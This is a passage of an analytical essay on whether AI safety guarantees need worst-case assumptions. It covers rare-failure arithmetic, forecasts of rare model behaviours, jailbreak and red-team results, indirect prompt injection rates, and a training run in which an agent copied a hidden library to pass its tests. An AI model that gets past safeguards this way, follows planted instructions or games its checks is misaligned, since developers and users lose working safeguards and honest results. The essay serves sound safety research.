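Even if every user means well, a guarantee must still specify which input sequences it covers. Someone who can't describe next year's traffic may prefer a guarantee that covers every sequence. Christiano gives this reason in *Online guarantees and AI control*, where he compares two guarantees that a predictor will do almost as well as the best rule in some reference class. The "batch" guarantee covers only new examples from the same distribution as the training data, while the online guarantee, a regret bound, covers any sequence.

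He finds the batch guarantee "more or less impossible to use rigorously in a realistic scenario", because the data a system meets after training usually come from a different distribution. This can happen without anyone being hostile. Williams and colleagues mention new applications, world events, new tools, changes to privacy settings and the seasons as reasons why conversations change. An online guarantee still holds under all of these changes without anyone having to predict them, so the adversary in its proof represents our ignorance of future inputs.

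Christiano also considers the online guarantee almost as easy to achieve as the batch one. This is true of small classes of rules, where regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, but not of the cut-off on a continuous scale. He also notes that regret is typically proportional to the number of rules, not its logarithm, when the learner has to try an option to find out how good it is, as an assistant must if it learns nothing from refusing.

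Christiano points out another weakness, which matters more for catastrophes. Suppose a predictor beats the human reference on some trivial detail and gains 1,000 extra correct predictions in a million rounds. It can then get 1,000 important predictions wrong and still match the human's total. If the deployment involves fewer than 1,000 important decisions, every one of them can go wrong without breaking the guarantee. Christiano thinks this behaviour would be very unnatural. He suggests a stricter comparison that includes simple improvements on the predictor, such as a human who consults it but uses ordinary judgement on the important decisions, though he finds this unsatisfying. Not knowing what inputs will arrive is a good reason to want a guarantee for every sequence, but a guarantee about total performance is the wrong kind for rare disasters.

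### Six reasons to assume the worst

Ignorance is only one reason for worst-case thinking. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes several reasons that people often conflate. The right-hand column of the table shows what remains of each reason if nobody is hostile.

| Reason | If nobody is hostile |
|---|---|
| Something is optimizing against you | Fails, unless a search or training process has the same effect without intent |
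| Most of the possibilities are bad | Survives as a claim about frequency |
| A solution to the hardest case also works in easier ones | Survives as a research method |
| Effort is most useful in worlds worse than the expected one | Survives if disaster is less likely than not |
| Many individually unlikely failures add up | Survives |
| People tend to be too optimistic about their plans | Survives as a general correction |

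The difference between the top two rows matters most for premise 2. Shlegeris illustrates it with the training of an AI system. A misaligned AI (one with goals its developers didn't intend) would look for a gap in its developers' precautions, so removing most of the gaps achieves little. But nothing in the training process searches for a misaligned AI, so if half of the systems it could produce are safe, the developers have an even chance of getting a safe one. Likewise, a single prompt that causes disaster matters if someone is searching for it, while the risk from ordinary traffic depends on how common such prompts are.

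The argument from generality comes from cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that is secure under that assumption is also secure under milder ones. This is a good reason to value the bucket algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, which limits the added risk for any sequence of inputs on a line. But Shlegeris limits the argument to cases where the pessimistic assumptions don't make the problem impossible, and an impossibility theorem shows that here they do. So someone who wants a mistake bound for the cut-off can't use this argument to defend adversarial inputs and has to add something to the model, such as a mentor or a gap around the cut-off.

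The argument about effort doesn't imply that the worst case is likely either. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as safety research progresses. A little more progress then raises the chance of success most where the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, by about 25 times as much as where it is 1 per cent. Someone who expects things to go well should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than they expect. This is a reason to choose those scenarios for research, but premise 2 is about what deployed systems will encounter. Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with a similar distinction between believing that things will go badly and choosing to work on the cases where they do.

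Many unlikely failures can add up to a large risk. Shlegeris gives the example of a terrorist who joins the team that labels an AI system's training data. He doesn't think this is very likely, but he can imagine perhaps 100 scenarios that are about as plausible. If each had a 1 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 63 per cent.

### Rare failures in ordinary traffic

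The same arithmetic applies to queries. If each of N queries has an independent probability p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^N\approx 1-e^{-pN}.$$

If p is one in a billion and there are a billion queries, the probability is again 63 per cent. The following table is based on 2.5 billion queries a day, the volume United Nations University reports for ChatGPT.

| Chance of failure per query | At least one in a day | At least one in a year |
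|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 92% | practically certain |
| 1 in 100 billion | 2.5% | 99.99% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.25% | 60% |
| 1 in 100 trillion | 0.0025% | 0.9% |

To keep the yearly risk below 1 per cent, the failure rate has to be about one in 100 trillion queries. Counting failures in tests can't confirm a rate that low, because a developer would need about 300 trillion queries without a failure to be 95 per cent confident, which is more than 300 years of traffic. Williams and colleagues discuss a less extreme case, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Their audit of GPT-5.4 covered about 700,000 conversations, and it could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred at least once in about 35,000 conversations.

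The formula assumes that failures are independent, but real failures probably cluster. Suppose a billion queries consist of a million different requests, each sent 1,000 times, and a given request either always fails or never does. If p is one in a billion, the chance of any failure falls from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but a request that fails will do so 1,000 times unless somebody stops it. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. Clustering helps if a single failure is fatal, and for lesser harms it gives the developer a chance to step in after the first few.

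High query volume weakens the step from premise 2 to the conclusion, because a system can be safe in every test and still be almost certain to fail in deployment, even if nobody attacks it. However, high volume doesn't make the worst case relevant. A billion ordinary queries will typically include one that is more dangerous than all but a billionth of the traffic, but the most dangerous of the $10^{5000}$ possible 1,000-token prompts may be far worse and may never arrive.

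### Extrapolating to the most dangerous query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate how dangerous the worst query in a deployment will be from a much smaller test. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is how often it produces the harmful behaviour when the model responds many times. A query that the model refuses every time in a small test may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing that behaviour.

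The risks of separate queries combine as they do in the mentor model's survival product, and most of the total risk often comes from a few queries with high elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues use a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, to argue that $-\log Q(n)$ should fall as a power of $n$. They fit this relationship to the ten most dangerous test queries and extend it to larger $n$.

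Suppose one test query in 100 has at least a 1 in 100 million chance of causing harm, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. A tenfold increase in queries has halved the number of zeros in the odds, from eight to four. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have about a 1 per cent chance of causing harm, and the worst of 100,000 about a 10 per cent chance. Yet a test of 1,000 queries might never have produced a harmful response.

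Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. For four Anthropic models, they used the results of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the main method.

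Another experiment used no hostile requests. The researchers generated 100,000 instructions of the kind a company might give an assistant for sales, medical or business work, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, or 14 points when no instruction in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. The questions were artificial, so the answers are weak evidence of what an assistant would do at work, but the results suggest that forecasting from small tests can work for ordinary use as well as for misuse.

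The extrapolation covered at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a day of ChatGPT traffic would take more than six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to keep working at larger scales, but checking this would mean running the enormous tests the method is supposed to replace. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, though they note that adversaries may adapt to the model.

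Later results are less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast for 2,050 prompts based on a test of 250 was too low by a factor of about 60.

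Schwarzer and Niekum explain how this can happen even if both sets come from the same distribution. A dangerous kind of prompt may be too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment, like the fatal band that the mentor queries missed. If the model's behaviour on common prompts is a poor guide to its behaviour on the rare kind, no method that uses only common prompts can predict the failure.

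Their remedy is to train the model so that its most dangerous responses follow the pattern the forecast expects, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. Others estimate the probability of rare events directly, as in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites seven papers from 2026 that apply rare-event methods to language models.

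### When the inputs are merely unknown

Assuming that an adversary chooses whatever we don't know can greatly exaggerate the danger. Suppose the cut-off on the danger scale is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The requests can come in any sequence that doesn't depend on the cut-off, and the assistant doesn't know the sequence in advance. As before, the assistant bets that the cut-off is in the longer part of the range still in doubt.

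If the bet has a probability q of being wrong, the right answer supplies at least 2q bits of information about the cut-off on average. T requests can be divided by a cut-off in only T + 1 ways, so all the answers together supply at most $\log_2(T+1)$ bits. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

$$\tfrac12\log_2(T+1),$$

or about 10 in a million rounds, whatever the sequence. The coin-toss sequence of midpoints causes 500,000. The assistant is equally ignorant of the next request in both cases. The coin-toss sequence does far more damage because each request depends on the right answers to the earlier ones.

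The same argument works for any class of VC dimension d if the learner knows how likely each rule is to be correct. The limit on mistakes is then half of $d\log_2(eT/d)$, or about 90 in a million rounds for d = 10. A worst-case bound is therefore a very poor estimate for a sequence that is unknown but unrelated to the rule.

Users who aren't hostile may still base their requests on earlier answers. A customer whose payment the assistant refuses may try a smaller one, then a slightly larger one, and so search for the limit. If payments are in whole cents, this search soon runs out of new amounts to try. A refused request can be reworded in far more ways, and how closely people's rewordings follow the boundary of the right rule is an empirical question.

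Even a few mistakes are too many if the rule has fatal bands like the one that random requests hit, and those bands are wide enough for ordinary traffic to reach.

The worst case is sometimes irrelevant in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues observe that a deliberate search for failures can find some that are too rare to occur in practice. If a string of odd characters makes an assistant delete its owner's backups, and ordinary users send that string with a probability of $10^{-30}$ per query, then at 2.5 billion queries a day it should appear about once in $10^{18}$ years. A guarantee for every sequence would still have to cover that string, which is wasted effort for ordinary traffic. The estimate no longer applies if someone deliberately looks for such strings.

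## Jailbreakers and red-teamers as adversaries

Jailbreakers look for inputs that make an AI system do things its developer has trained it to refuse. Red-teamers do the same with the developer's agreement, so that the developer can fix whatever they find. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests on leading systems before and after release. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers systems released up to October 2025, its experts found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system whose safeguards they tested.

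That record poses a problem for premise 2, but it doesn't show that deployed systems face the adversary assumed in the proofs. The adversary in the halving attack sees every decision, chooses the target rule as it goes along, has unlimited turns, places each input exactly where it wants and supplies all the inputs. Real attackers are more limited in several ways, although they don't need all of these powers against most deployed systems.

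### Seeing the replies and knowing the rule

Jailbreakers are adaptive adversaries because they read each reply before writing the next prompt. They can also automate the process. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a session in which AISI's testers asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. A provider can limit the attacker to one bit of information per attempt by giving the same refusal whichever safeguard was triggered, but one bit per attempt is enough for the halving attack.

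Official testers often get much more help than ordinary jailbreakers. OpenAI gave AISI internal policy documents, prototypes of its safeguards and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and it switched off some enforcement. Some of AISI's results therefore come from experts with unusual help, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

A jailbreaker can't choose the target rule during the conversation, since it is already settled that the right response to a request for an anthrax recipe is to refuse. The developer knows this too, so a successful jailbreak is a different kind of error from the ones in the proofs. There, the assistant errs on a midpoint because nothing it has seen so far determines the right answer. A jailbreak works even though the right answer is already known, because the model doesn't recognize the reworded request or doesn't reliably refuse requests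 it recognizes.

One could reply that the model has learned the rule for familiar wordings but not for every possible string of text. On this view, the jailbreaker is looking for a region that training didn't cover, so a jailbreak is more like the fatal band that the mentor's answers missed than like a midpoint.

Some requests do lie close to the boundary between benign and harmful. For example, a program's maintainer and a thief who wants to break into it may both ask an assistant to find its flaws. AISI notes that categories of misuse with fewer benign uses may be easier to defend, much as a gap around the cut-off limits the assistant to seven mistakes. Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that safeguards against biological misuse took five hours to defeat, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. However, AISI attributes the strength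 of safeguards mostly to developers' effort, and biology is among the areas where developers have put in the most.

### What a try costs

Real attackers spend time and money and risk losing their accounts, while the formal adversary takes each turn without any of these constraints. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on one of them, and more than seven hours to develop a new attack on the other. Both attacks got answers to requests about biological misuse.

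In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI priced such attacks for four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers built a toolkit that combines more than 60 publicly documented techniques, and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on over three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking. The counts in the table come from the press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

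| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

On Grok, about one in 16 random attacks was a universal jailbreak, rising to about three in four with expert guidance. Results of zero are harder to interpret, and FAR.AI describes its leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so an attacker might need only a few hundred more tries.

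GPT-5.6 illustrates how much the results of a jailbreak search depend on who is searching. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's account, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before the model's launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI fixed the attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. A model can therefore score perfectly against combinations of known techniques and still fail against experts who have a few hours to work. Attackers may also come to need less expert time, because AISI announced an automated method in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

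Developers also pay for many jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports automated searches for universal jailbreaks that used computation equivalent to more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100 chip. OpenAI also offered outsiders $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's biology safeguards, with testing from April to July 2026, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*. The reward would cover a search costing $14,200, though an attacker who wants to hurt people has other reasons to pay for one.

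A high refusal rate also offers less protection when an attacker can keep trying. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If tries were independent, an attacker would need 26 to have a 90 per cent chance of getting past Astra, compared with five for Sol, and 26 tries is not much of an obstacle. But a prompt that fails once will probably fail again, so the real improvement may be larger.

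Bans can limit the number of tries more than refusals can. If the provider detects each attempt with probability b and closes the account, the chance that an account survives n attempts is $(1-b)^n$. When b is 1 per cent, that chance is 37 per cent for 100 attempts but only 0.004 per cent for 1,000. An account lasts for 100 attempts on average, so someone who needs 1,000 has to open about ten. Bans therefore make an attack harder but don't cap the total number of attempts, unless accounts are hard to get. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a related measure, in which GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. The proofs assume an adversary whose earlier attempts have no such consequences.

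These measures take time to work. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a group that Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors. The group used Anthropic's coding agent to try to break into about thirty organizations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. A group with government funding could easily afford $14,200. More recently, the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department have suffered AI-assisted attacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. It is unclear whether those attackers had to defeat any safeguards.

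### Exact prompts, few rounds

Attackers control exactly what they type, but not everything that reaches the model. The company running the assistant adds its own instructions, separate classifiers may block the prompt or the reply, and the model's replies vary at random. Someone who plants instructions on a web page for an AI agent to read controls even less of the input. A universal jailbreak has to work reliably despite these limits, and AISI's universal jailbreaks get answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

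Real attackers most clearly lack the power to control every round. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* puts AISI's total at 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the messages ChatGPT receives in one day. In the halving example, an attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the traffic could force thousands of mistakes, but one who controlled a millionth of it would get a single turn in a million rounds.

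### One failing input, and how often it arrives

AISI's attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful responses, a success rate of about 3.4 per cent, and every model failed at least some of the time. It would be a mistake to read this as the rate at which deployed systems fail. Let a be the share of requests that are attacks, s the success rate of an attack and f the failure rate on all other requests. Then

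$$\text{failure rate}=a\,s+(1-a)\,f.$$

A red team estimates what fraction of attacks succeed, or just proves that some do. Its results don't measure what fraction of users' messages are attacks, because the red-teamers decided how many attacks to send. If one message in a million is an attack and 3.4 per cent of attacks succeed, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages include about 85 successful attacks. If one message in a thousand is an attack, they include about 85,000.

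OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 allows a direct comparison of selected inputs with ordinary ones. On a set of challenging prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol produced disallowed sexual content 5.2 per cent of the time. OpenAI forecast a rate of 0.07 per cent in ordinary conversations, about 70 times lower. Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the challenging prompts, but OpenAI forecast that its rate in ordinary conversations would be 40 per cent higher than GPT-5.5's.

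An older experiment found a much wider gap. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, built a filter to stop a language model from continuing stories in ways that injured someone. On ordinary story prompts, the filter reduced the rate of injurious continuations from about 2.4 per cent to 0.003 per cent. Yet contractors trying to fool it found a failure in about 20 minutes, or 13 minutes with a tool that suggested edits. The researchers then trained the filter on such failures, which increased those times to 44 and 26 minutes. This training made no measurable difference on ordinary prompts, where the failure rate was already almost too low to measure.

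These results support the objection as long as nobody shares the failing inputs. Once somebody does, a and s can both rise sharply, because people who could never have found the input can now send it. A string that ordinary users would not type in $10^{18}$ years can become common within a day. If 1,000 people use a jailbreak that cost $14,200 to find, the cost is $14.20 per person. Others had already published the attack that took AISI's experts ten minutes. FAR.AI reports that some components of its successful jailbreaks came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about 15 minutes.

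Attackers can also choose which model to attack. If Claude Fable 5 refuses a request, they can try Grok 4.5. When several models share a capability, an attacker only has to jailbreak the least robust of them, so that model's robustness matters more than the industry average.

Even a successful jailbreak rarely causes a catastrophe. AISI notes that its compliance measure doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks that get past cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI argues in its system card that severe harm requires a series of steps to succeed, and that there are safeguards at each step.

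If an attacker needed five steps and had an independent 10 per cent chance at each, they would succeed on average once in 100,000 attempts. But a universal jailbreak can make the steps succeed together. AISI found one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

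### Models that repeat their mistakes

Mistake bounds apply to a learner that corrects itself after each error, as the four-rule assistant does. A deployed language model usually doesn't learn this way. Its developer trains it, freezes its parameters and gives everyone the same version until the next update. If that version has some chance of responding harmfully to a prompt, the chance stays about the same each time someone sends the prompt.

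If the developer had frozen the four-rule assistant with the rule Open when the target rule was Lenient, the assistant would delete the backups whenever anyone asked. The Littlestone dimension of the class would still be 2, but there would be no limit on the number of mistakes. An attacker could cause them by sending one bad input repeatedly, without a binary search or control of every round.

The objection that the proofs assume too powerful an adversary is therefore incomplete. The proofs also assume a better learner than the models now in use, and even a weak adversary can do unlimited damage to a system that never learns.

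The developer and the model together do learn, but slowly. Someone reports a jailbreak, and the developer reproduces it, adds a defence and tests again. In the meantime, other people can go on using it. If attackers find M separate weaknesses and exploit each one u times a day for the D days it takes to fix it, the number of harmful responses is

$$M\cdot u\cdot D.$$

If a system has 100 weaknesses, and each is used 50 times a day for the three days it takes to fix, the total is 15,000 uses. At best, a mistake bound limits M, the number of weaknesses.

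Even a limit on M requires each repair to rule out a good part of what could still go wrong, and a repair to a language model may do much less. OpenAI told SC Media that GPT-5 had gone through about 5,000 hours of red-teaming, but at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken it after its release. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and the US Commerce Department responded with export controls that led to a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model. According to CybersecAsia, Anthropic brought it back with a classifier that it said blocks that exploit in more than 99 per cent of cases. If each try had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 100 tries would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The 99 per cent figure also does not cover other exploits.

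The halving algorithm also never restores a rule it has eliminated, but a new version of a language model can lose defences that the old one had. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the conditions under which the two models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

SecureBio tests AI systems for biological risks. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model, tested with its separate biology classifiers switched off. Unlike GPT-6 Astra, this variant rarely refused the requests in one test. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused them all. Variants with all the production safeguards had refused the task throughout, so the lapse affected only one layer of protection. OpenAI now tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier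 rounds, which provides some of the memory that the halving algorithm has by design.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the extreme case. The developer can't patch the copies, so D has no limit, and users can remove the trained-in refusals cheaply or switch off any monitoring. The developer also has no accounts to ban. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

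### A decade of broken defences

Research on image classifiers suggests that patching may not lead to a secure system. About ten years before the computer security researcher Carlini gave his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, researchers found that changes too small for people to notice could make a classifier label a photograph of a cat as guacamole with 99 per cent confidence. Carlini says that the field has since written more than 9,000 papers on this problem and made very limited progress. The best accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images rose steadily until 2020, then levelled off. He also uses a defence published at a leading security conference to show how fragile defences can be. The model classified 92 per cent of ordinary images correctly, but only 5 per cent of altered ones after he changed a single character in the attack code.

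Carlini finds this especially worrying because he can tell within two days whether an image defence works, and he doubts that anyone can do the same for a language model. He says text might be easier to defend because it has far fewer possible inputs than images, but that nobody would know whether a defence had succeeded. He advises people working on AI alignment to choose problems that don't require solving this one first.

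He also concedes that the field may have set itself too hard a problem by assuming an attacker who has full access to the model and can change any pixel. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) centre their criticism on this in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. They argue that researchers accept unrealistic attacks, demand almost perfect defences, and ignore every protection outside the model.

Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who is assumed to have full access to the detection model. Even the version with partial knowledge assumes that the attacker knows roughly 30 per cent of a week's access requests, or nearly 25,000, while Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would see about 140. They add that attackers usually have to probe a model many times before they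 can fool it. This probing doesn't look like normal use, so simple detection methods can often stop an attack before it starts.

I think this criticism is right about the hospital, where staff have no reason to query the detector. It is weaker for a public assistant, which is meant to answer strangers' queries. Thousands of automated prompts about anthrax are conspicuous, but a few dozen carefully worded ones may not be. FAR.AI's attacks on Grok and Gemini used prompts and did not require access to the models' parameters. Full access is a special case for closed models, although every user of an open-weight model has it.

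Carlini gives another reason to study adversaries, even if the only concern is accidents. He argues that if someone trying to cause a failure can't, chance won't cause it either, because the adversary could have found anything chance would produce. This holds for an adversary with unlimited tries, but a red team has far fewer tries than ordinary users do. Suppose ordinary prompts trigger some failure once in a million times. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on each model would probably miss it unless the search happened to lead toward it, whereas ChatGPT's users would encounter it about 2,500 times a day. Red-teamers also look for particular kinds of failure, and a search for weapons recipes won't reveal how often an assistant claims to have finished work it hasn't done.

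## Worst-case inputs from other agents and from optimization

Even when nobody is attacking an AI system, some process can also select inputs that cause it to fail. Other agents write what the system reads and bargain with it for their own ends. A search may choose among the system's options using a score that is occasionally wrong. The system's own earlier answers may also become its training data.

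### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

An agent that handles email or browses the web takes in strangers' text along with its user's request. Anyone can put instructions in that text hoping the agent will follow them, a technique security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Both kinds of text reach the model in the same form, so it has to work out which instructions to follow.

The 1.8 million attempts against 22 models mentioned earlier came from a public competition that allowed both planted instructions and direct requests. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), planted instructions succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct requests. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, at 36.8 against 4.2 per cent. (These rates seem to count whole interactions instead of single attempts, which would explain why they are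 higher than the overall 3.4 per cent.)

In a later competition limited to planted instructions, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 3.2 per cent succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. If attempts were independent, an agent with the lower rate would have an even chance of obeying at least one planted instruction after reading 139 of them, and an agent with the higher rate would have the same chance after reading eight.

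As with jailbreaks, these figures show what skilled attackers can do. The planted instructions that agents meet in practice seem much milder. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for such instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Most were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI systems away. A few aimed to steal data or delete the reader's files, but they were crude. Malicious instructions increased by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media, and the search could have missed unusual wordings.

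The typical author therefore has nothing against the agent's owner. A shop that wants assistants to recommend it may never have heard of the assistant it misleads. Google also found an elaborate example that seemed to come from automated promotion software. If such software tried many wordings and kept whichever worked best, it would select for wordings that make the agent fail, without anyone wishing the agent's owner harm.

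In the terms used for the proofs, someone who writes a web page is an oblivious adversary, because they write the text before the agent reads it. This gives the agent little protection if the writer can test the text on a copy of the same model first.

### Agents that deal with each other repeatedly

An agent on the other side of a negotiation does respond. Suppose a company's purchasing assistant should pay at most $500 for an item, but a flaw makes it accept any price up to $540. If sellers' prices are spread evenly between zero and $1,000, the assistant wrongly accepts the 4 per cent that fall between $500 and $540 and handles the other 96 per cent correctly.

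Now suppose the seller also uses an agent, which raises its price after each acceptance and lowers it after each refusal. By halving the range each time, it can find the assistant's limit to within a dollar in ten offers. It then asks for about $539 every time, and the assistant is wrong in almost every later deal. The flaw is the same size as before, and the seller's agent can exploit it just by searching for a good price, without information about the correct limit of $500.

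Repetition makes the difference here, along with the fact that the assistant, like the frozen models described earlier, doesn't learn from its errors.

### A search that selects errors

A score can be right on nearly every input that arises naturally and still be wrong on the one that a search selects. Suppose a score is wrongly high for one candidate in a million, and a search compares ten million candidates. The chance that the search includes at least one of these wrongly scored candidates is about $1-e^{-10}$, or 99.995 per cent, by the earlier formula for rare failures in ordinary traffic.

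If an unsound candidate scores higher than every sound one, the search returns it. In ordinary use, the same scoring would be wrong in about ten of ten million judgements, but the search makes only one choice, which is almost certainly wrong.

The condition that the error outscores every sound candidate matters a great deal. Suppose candidate quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the score adds an independent random error of the same size. The highest score among ten million candidates is then about 7.5, and on average half of that is real quality. So although the score is half noise, the search still returns a good candidate, with a quality of about 3.7 when the best available is about 5.3.

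Rare, large errors cause the trouble. Suppose we add worthless candidates that score 20, at a rate of one in a million. The table shows the gains and risks of comparing more candidates.

| Candidates compared | Average quality of the winner if no worthless candidate is present | Chance that a worthless candidate wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 63% |
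| 10,000,000 | 3.7 | 99.995% |

Comparing ten thousand times as many candidates adds 1.4 to the quality of a sound winner, but it raises the risk from negligible to nearly certain. A test on a few thousand random candidates would probably not reveal any flaw in the score.

One reply is that training needs only limited optimization against any one version of a score. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, which predicts how human raters would judge a response. They can optimize for a while, collect ratings of the model's new responses, update the reward model and continue. They usually also penalize the model for moving too far from where it started. The reward model then only has to be accurate for responses close to the current ones, and nobody searches ten million candidates with one fixed score.

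I think this reply is right about the rate of errors. If we split the ten million candidates into 10,000 rounds of 1,000, the chance that a worthless candidate wins a given round is 0.1 per cent. But about ten worthless candidates will still win across all the rounds, unless correcting one also corrects others. Splitting up the search has replaced one nearly certain error with about ten errors in 10,000 choices. This makes the average choice much better but doesn't help someone who can't tolerate any errors. It does give raters a chance to catch each error during training, before it can do harm outside training.

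How much that chance helps depends on whether raters recognize a bad response that looks good, and on whether new ratings arrive before training has reinforced the error. Ratings are expensive, so developers have a reason to keep using each version of the reward model for longer. The reply also doesn't apply to a deployed system that searches for plans using a score that nobody updates.

Training sometimes reinforces errors before anyone notices. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the "reward hacks" it has observed, which are ways to earn a reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI also describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent found a weakness in the test set-up, copied the hidden original into its answer and was rewarded. OpenAI discovered this only when it reviewed old training runs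 after a serious incident, and found that this kind of cheating had increased during those runs.

### Settling at the limit

Search can also produce difficult inputs when the score is accurate. Suppose an assistant plans which of a company's old backups to delete. Every deletion saves money but slightly increases the risk of losing data, and the company accepts that risk up to a limit. The plan that saves the most money uses up all the risk the company will accept. In general, if the score keeps rising up to and past a rule's boundary, the best permitted plan lies on that boundary. An optimizer's plans therefore cluster at the boundary of the target rule, where random plans would seldom fall.

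A second system that learns to check these plans may then face something very like an adversary, even though neither system is trying to make the other fail. Suppose the checker knows only that the limit lies within some range, and it approves any plan up to the middle of that range. The planner submits a plan exactly at the middle, the checker approves it, and an auditor then says whether the plan was acceptable. Either answer halves the range, and the next plan falls at the new middle, which recreates the halving sequence. If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, the checker wrongly approves half of the plans.

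A checker that approved only what auditors had already accepted would avoid these errors, but the plans would never improve.

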